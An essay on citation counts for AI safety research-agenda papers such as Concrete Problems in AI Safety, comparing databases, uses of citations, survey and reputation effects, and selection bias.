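TMLR now warns that a paper generated entirely by AI, with little or no human involvement, is unlikely to meet its criteria "at least with current AI systems". The warning appears under the question of whether a paper is interesting and clear, not the one about evidence. A paper could therefore fail on this point despite having genuine experiments, or pass without any if it is carefully argued.

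One of TMLR's editors-in-chief, Nihar Shah, tried a more direct check in August 2026, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026). Shah picked ten submissions that were due for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk. Authors of seven turned up, but for three of those papers they couldn't answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper was about or what a symbol meant. TMLR rejected all ten. Since Shah chose only submissions already due for rejection, the result doesn't show how often authors can't explain their papers. The check would work just as well on an agenda paper, because someone who has thought hard about side effects can explain, without having run the experiment, why a penalty on change makes a robot block the doorway.

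## How often these papers are cited, and for what

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has thousands of citations, but the count varies by database. Google Scholar listed 3,661 in 2025, or about 400 for each year since publication, while a citation aggregator has listed 2,149. Neither figure is current, and they may come from different months. But at 400 citations a year, the difference would take almost four years to build up, so timing probably isn't the main reason for it.

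Either number is far above the average for AI safety articles. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, covers about 45,000 AI safety articles released between 2018 and 2023. They averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. These figures are estimates, because ETO used a very broad definition of safety and a machine learning model that sometimes picks the wrong articles.

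Citations are also spread unevenly, so the average article is not a typical one. ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024 imply that 14% of American AI safety articles received about 68% of all citations to such articles. If every article attracted citations at random and at the same rate, an average of 28 would give a standard deviation of √28, or about 5, and nearly all articles would have between 17 and 39. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* notes that real counts are much more uneven than this. Papers with thousands of citations are therefore unusual, but a few can be expected in a field like this.

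### Five papers of different ages

| Paper | First public | Peer-reviewed venue | Years to collect citations by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 21 June 2016 | None known | 10.5 |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | 28 September 2021 | None known | 5.2 |
| *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* | July 2023 | TMLR, 2023 | 3.4 |
| *Foundational Challenges* | April 2024 | TMLR, 2024 | 2.6 |
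| *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* | 2025 | TMLR, 2025 | Under 2 |

The five papers can't be ranked by citations because no counts for all of them from the same database on the same day have turned up. Even with such counts, dividing each one by the paper's age would not make the comparison fair, because the number of papers that could cite them has grown quickly. ETO found that yearly output of AI safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, which means it doubled about every two and a half years.

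It would be better to compare these papers by the share of each year's safety articles that cite them than by citation counts, because the number of safety articles published each year has grown. If a fixed share of each year's articles cited a certain paper, and this came to 100 citations in 2018, it would come to 412 in 2023. The paper would seem to have become four times as influential, although researchers were no more likely to cite it. A paper from 2023 would also have a higher yearly average than an equally popular paper from 2016, since all its citations come from years with more articles.

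*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, also found that the number of publications per year had been growing since 2016. The review attributes this growth partly to the spread of deep learning, which would have raised more safety concerns even if *Concrete Problems* had not been published that year.

### Why databases disagree

Google Scholar and Web of Science give different citation counts mainly because they cover different material. Google Scholar searches the web for anything that looks like scholarship, including theses, reports and preprints, whereas Web of Science builds its main collection from selected journals, books and conference proceedings. This puts a preprint that was never published in any of these, such as *Concrete Problems*, at a disadvantage in Web of Science. A large share of the papers citing it are probably preprints too.

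Databases also differ in what they count as a citation. Rankless, a website that draws on the open database OpenAlex, counts "indexed" citations, which must come from papers that somebody else has cited. It therefore leaves out citations made by a new paper until somebody else cites that paper, which particularly lowers the counts for recent work in a fast-growing field.

Some records are also wrong. Rankless' page on Dario Amodei, the lead author of *Concrete Problems*, describes him as a scholar of cognitive neuroscience with 14 papers. These include studies of salamander retinas and cancer cells from his earlier career, but not *Concrete Problems*. The page lists 17,900 citations in total and 1,100 indexed ones. Anyone who used this record to measure his influence on AI safety would conclude that he had none. Rankless does warn that records can be incomplete and that authors can be difficult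 to tell apart.

A paper that changes its title can end up with two database records. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) is a position paper that defines interpretability, proposes ways to evaluate it and lists open questions. Rankless' *Been Kim* has a separate entry, with 55 indexed citations, for "A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability", which has the same two authors and year and is apparently the same paper under an earlier title. Judged by that entry alone, the position paper would seem to have a fifth as many citations as *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, a 2016 conference paper by Kim and others with 277. The RLHF paper carries a similar risk because it exists as both a preprint and a journal article, which a database may list as separate works.

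### What people cite an agenda for

Citation databases count every reference the same way, whatever the citing paper used it for. The papers below illustrate the range of uses. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each use is.

| Citing paper | What it cites | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues (2018) | *Concrete Problems*, on side effects | A problem to solve |
| Turner and colleagues (2019) | *Concrete Problems*, on side effects | A problem to solve, with a long quotation explaining it |
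| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) | *Concrete Problems*, as a whole | A list to revise and expand |
| Casper and colleagues (2023) | *Concrete Problems*, on scalable oversight | A term |
| Raji and Dobbe (2024) | *Concrete Problems*, as a whole | Disagreement |
| *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) | Doshi-Velez and Kim | A definition |
| Vaid (2026) | *Concrete Problems*, on reward hacking | A definition |

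Only the first two tried to solve one of the listed problems, which is the use the list's authors most hoped for. Those citations are stronger evidence of influence than the others, because the researchers spent months on a question that the list had described. Citing a paper for a definition takes much less commitment. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) takes its definition of interpretability, the ability to explain a model to humans in understandable terms, from Doshi-Velez and Kim, and then makes its own argument about how the field should change. Its authors could have written a similar definition without the position paper.

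A lack of experiments matters least when a paper is cited for a definition. Vaid, for example, needed a definition of reward hacking before running any experiments. A definition can be unclear or incomplete, but there is no baseline to compare it with.

Raji and Dobbe's critique of *Concrete Problems* counts as a citation of it. If many others had agreed and published similar critiques, the higher citation count would have made the paper look more successful.

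Some papers cite several agendas together. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) cites both *Concrete Problems* and *Foundational Challenges*, so one literature review raised both citation counts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) cites *Concrete Problems* and a post from the Alignment Forum, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI alignment takes place. A database that doesn't index the forum can't count citations to its posts. Hendrycks's follow-up list, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, is also a forum post, so a low count for it would be weak evidence that researchers had ignored it.

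Citation counts also miss influence outside research papers. The National Science Foundation and the NeurIPS workshop on ML safety both drew on *Unsolved Problems* in their calls for submissions. Either call probably did more to promote the paper's ideas than a hundred passing citations, but citation databases don't usually cover these calls.

### Which papers to compare them with

Among papers that share authors with *Concrete Problems*, the best comparison is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the early RLHF paper by Christiano, Amodei, Leike and others. It has two authors in common with *Concrete Problems*, came out a year later and reports experiments. If researchers cited both papers equally, that would suggest the authors' names mattered more than the type of paper.

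But even this comparison is seriously flawed, because RLHF became a standard way to train chatbots, so anyone who writes about chatbot training has a reason to cite the 2017 paper. If that paper has more citations, the reason might be that experiments attract citations, or only that its method turned out to be extremely useful. Counting only citations from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 would reduce the problem.

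Comparison with papers from outside safety can show whether safety is a special case. Doshi-Velez and Kim's position paper was a preprint, like *Concrete Problems*. Like the RLHF paper, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz and colleagues, combines a survey with open problems. It covers how to train a model on data that stays on people's devices. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues, is about the cost of maintaining machine learning software. It has no experiments, and NeurIPS published it.

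Sculley and colleagues' paper is useful even without a citation count, because a leading conference accepted it a year before *Concrete Problems* appeared. It was an influential paper that described problems and reported no experiments. A special tolerance for AI safety can't explain its acceptance.

These papers also lack citation counts taken from one database on one day. They come to mind as comparisons because they are all famous, so the comparison also needs agendas that few people cite. A good first candidate is Jacob Steinhardt's "AI Alignment Research Overview". In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, he lists it with *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems* as three of his "position papers on research agendas". It has much the same purpose as the other two but is much less well known. MIRI's 2016 machine learning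 agenda and Hendrycks's forum post are other candidates.

### Four explanations

People could explain the success of agenda papers in at least four ways, and each way predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Reviewers exempt the genre from the demand for experiments | Agenda papers by unknown authors get through ordinary review about as often as other papers |
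| The papers avoided review | Agendas that went through review are rare, or attract far fewer citations |
| Famous authors draw citations | The same authors' lesser agendas do well, and good agendas by unknown authors do badly |
| Surveys attract more citations in every field | Agendas do about as well as surveys of the same age and subject, inside and outside safety |

Citation counts are poor evidence for the exemption, because people can cite a paper for a point of their own without judging whether it should have been published. A researcher can cite *Concrete Problems* for a definition and, as a reviewer, reject another agenda paper for lack of experiments without being inconsistent.

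*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that checked alignment papers for five signs of good evidence. None of the papers had results that someone else had independently confirmed. They did best on stating their limitations openly, though they rarely gave their uncertainty in a structured form. This suggests that alignment researchers hold each other to fairly loose standards of evidence, even for papers with experiments, and that the standard they meet best, stating limitations, is one an agenda paper can easily meet too. But the study grouped papers by subject, not by whether they reported experiments, so it doesn't show whether agenda papers get special treatment.

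*Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems* could become public without experiments because they avoided peer review, but that doesn't explain why they were cited. Many other preprints also skipped peer review, and most will never have close to 2,000 citations.

The RLHF paper also fits this explanation poorly, because TMLR reviewed it and ICLR later invited it to a conference. One could reply that people were reading the preprint before TMLR accepted it. A fair test would separate the citations from before and after acceptance, but the preprint came out less than six months before the acceptance, and a citation that appears in December may be in a paper written in August.

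### The advantage of surveys

There is strong evidence from many fields that surveys attract extra citations. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, measured this advantage across a wide range of subjects. *Citations in Software Engineering* (2019) cites an earlier literature review that found seven studies supporting the advantage and none against it. It also reports that reviews of research on testing websites and graphical interfaces had more citations than the original studies, both in total and per year.

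*Classical Machine Learning* (2024) ranked machine learning articles by their Web of Science citations up to the end of 2022. Pan and Yang's *A survey on transfer learning* came seventh, with 9,923 citations. It came fifth for citations in 2022 alone, ahead of some of the papers above it in the overall ranking. The top article, with 30,449 citations, introduced scikit-learn, a free software library.

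*Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) says that highly cited papers often "help others make progress", and gives datasets, benchmarks, tools, surveys and textbooks as examples. Agenda papers fit this description well. *Concrete Problems*, for example, gave readers a summary of earlier work, names for five problems and some experiments to try, and a reader could use any one of these without the others.

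The popularity of surveys is the best supported of the four explanations, but it has limits. *Concrete Problems* and the RLHF paper both review a lot of earlier work, so they should attract citations as surveys do. *Unsolved Problems* reviews less and proposes more, so it should have fewer citations than a survey of the same age on the same subjects if surveys' popularity is the whole explanation.

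The citation advantage of surveys is also only an average. *Tell Me How to Survey* (2021) describes a collection of 9,321 computer science surveys, selected for quality from more than 41,000. Even in this selection, 17.8% had no citations and only 5.3% had more than 500. *Concrete Problems* has more than 500 by either count, and because so few surveys do, being a survey does not explain its citations.

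Smyth and Cunningham found that the citation advantage of reviews has also been shrinking as reviews make up a larger share of all publications. The agenda papers in TMLR therefore face more competition than *Concrete Problems* did, so a lower citation count for one of them would not necessarily mean it is a worse paper.

### The advantage of well-known authors

Well-known scientists tend to get more credit than others for similar work. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton named this the "Matthew effect", after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Citation data on AI safety are consistent with this effect, at least for institutions. ETO's *AI safety* gives averages for articles from 2019 to 2024. The last two columns below are derived from its figures for each institution's articles in the top 10% by citations for their year.

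| Where at least one author worked | Citations per article | Share of articles in the top 10% | Citations per article outside the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 48.1 | 14% | 18 |
| Stanford | 71.1 | 21% | 25 |
| Berkeley | 84.4 | 21% | 28 |
| Microsoft | 99.7 | 26% | 26 |

Articles from the three institutions get more citations even outside the top 10%, so a few famous papers can't account for the whole difference. But articles from well-known employers don't always get more citations than others, as IBM's average was 45, slightly below the national average.

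These figures can't separate the effect of an institution's reputation from the quality of its articles. Stanford and Berkeley attract strong researchers, and Microsoft can pay for large experiments, so their articles might be cited more even if nobody knew where they came from. An article with authors at two institutions also counts in full for both, so *Unsolved Problems* would count for Google and for Berkeley. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which compares companies with universities, adjusts for this by dividing up the citations.

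*Concrete Problems* appeared when its authors were less well known than they are now. Amodei had not yet co-founded Anthropic. Steinhardt was still a graduate student at Stanford in October 2016, when Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, listed a grant of $88,050 to him for a summer programme. Part of their reputation today comes from the paper, so that part can't explain its early success.

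For *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the authors' employers may have mattered more than their names. OpenAI announced the paper the day it appeared, in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), and said that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym. Google's announcement, written by Olah, followed a day later.

An early start like this can have lasting effects. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* reports that citations soon after publication predict later ones, with occasional exceptions called "sleeping beauties", which researchers ignore for years and then discover. A simple model shows how this could happen even between equally good papers. Suppose two papers compete for citations, and each one's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the number it already has, plus one. Publicity gives paper A nine citations in its first month, while paper B has none.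 A is then ten times as likely as B to get the next citation, and of the next 1,100, A can expect 1,000 and B 100.

Real readers do judge quality, and a better paper would attract more citations both early and late, so the fact that early citations predict later ones fits both accounts. Telling them apart would require papers of similar quality that received different amounts of publicity by chance. Steinhardt's three agendas come closer to this than most comparisons because they share an author. If his least-known agenda really does have few citations, his name was not enough to make an agenda popular. But the three differ in their co-authors, publicity and form of publication, so comparing them can't show which of these made the difference.

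Many smaller factors also affect citation counts. *Citations in Software Engineering* found that papers with shorter titles had more citations, and in one of its two types of analysis title length mattered more than the number of authors or countries. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is five words long, and the full title of the RLHF paper is eleven. A study of 140,000 papers also found that those with shorter titles had more citations, but a study of 150 medical articles found the opposite. Since even the direction of such effects is uncertain, a difference in citations between two particular papers is hard to interpret.

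### What choosing famous papers hides

This history includes its three main papers because they became well known, so their citation counts are almost useless for judging the genre. Suppose that five of 100 agenda papers get 1,000 citations each and the other 95 get two each, while 100 methods papers get 60 each. Someone who looked only at the five would conclude that agenda papers are cited far more than methods papers, although most are cited far less.

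In this example, the average agenda has about 52 citations, fewer than the average methods paper, and any given agenda has a 95% chance of getting only two. But the five most-cited papers are all agendas, so someone who looked only at famous papers would conclude that agendas do very well. Citation counts for real methods papers also vary a great deal. The example shows only that the most famous papers can all belong to a genre whose papers usually get few citations.

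Choosing famous papers also makes it harder to test the explanations. All the well-known agendas have long reviews of earlier work, well-connected authors, or both, so studying only these papers can't establish what either contributes alone. That would require little-known agendas with long reviews and little-known agendas by well-connected authors, chosen without knowing their citation counts.

The preregistered full study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* will draw a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four areas, and more than one person will code each paper. To study citations, researchers could draw a similar sample from a single year, such as 2021, record who wrote each paper and whether it is an agenda or a survey, and only then look up its citations. The sample would have to be much larger than 30, because agendas are probably rare and highly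 cited ones rarer still.
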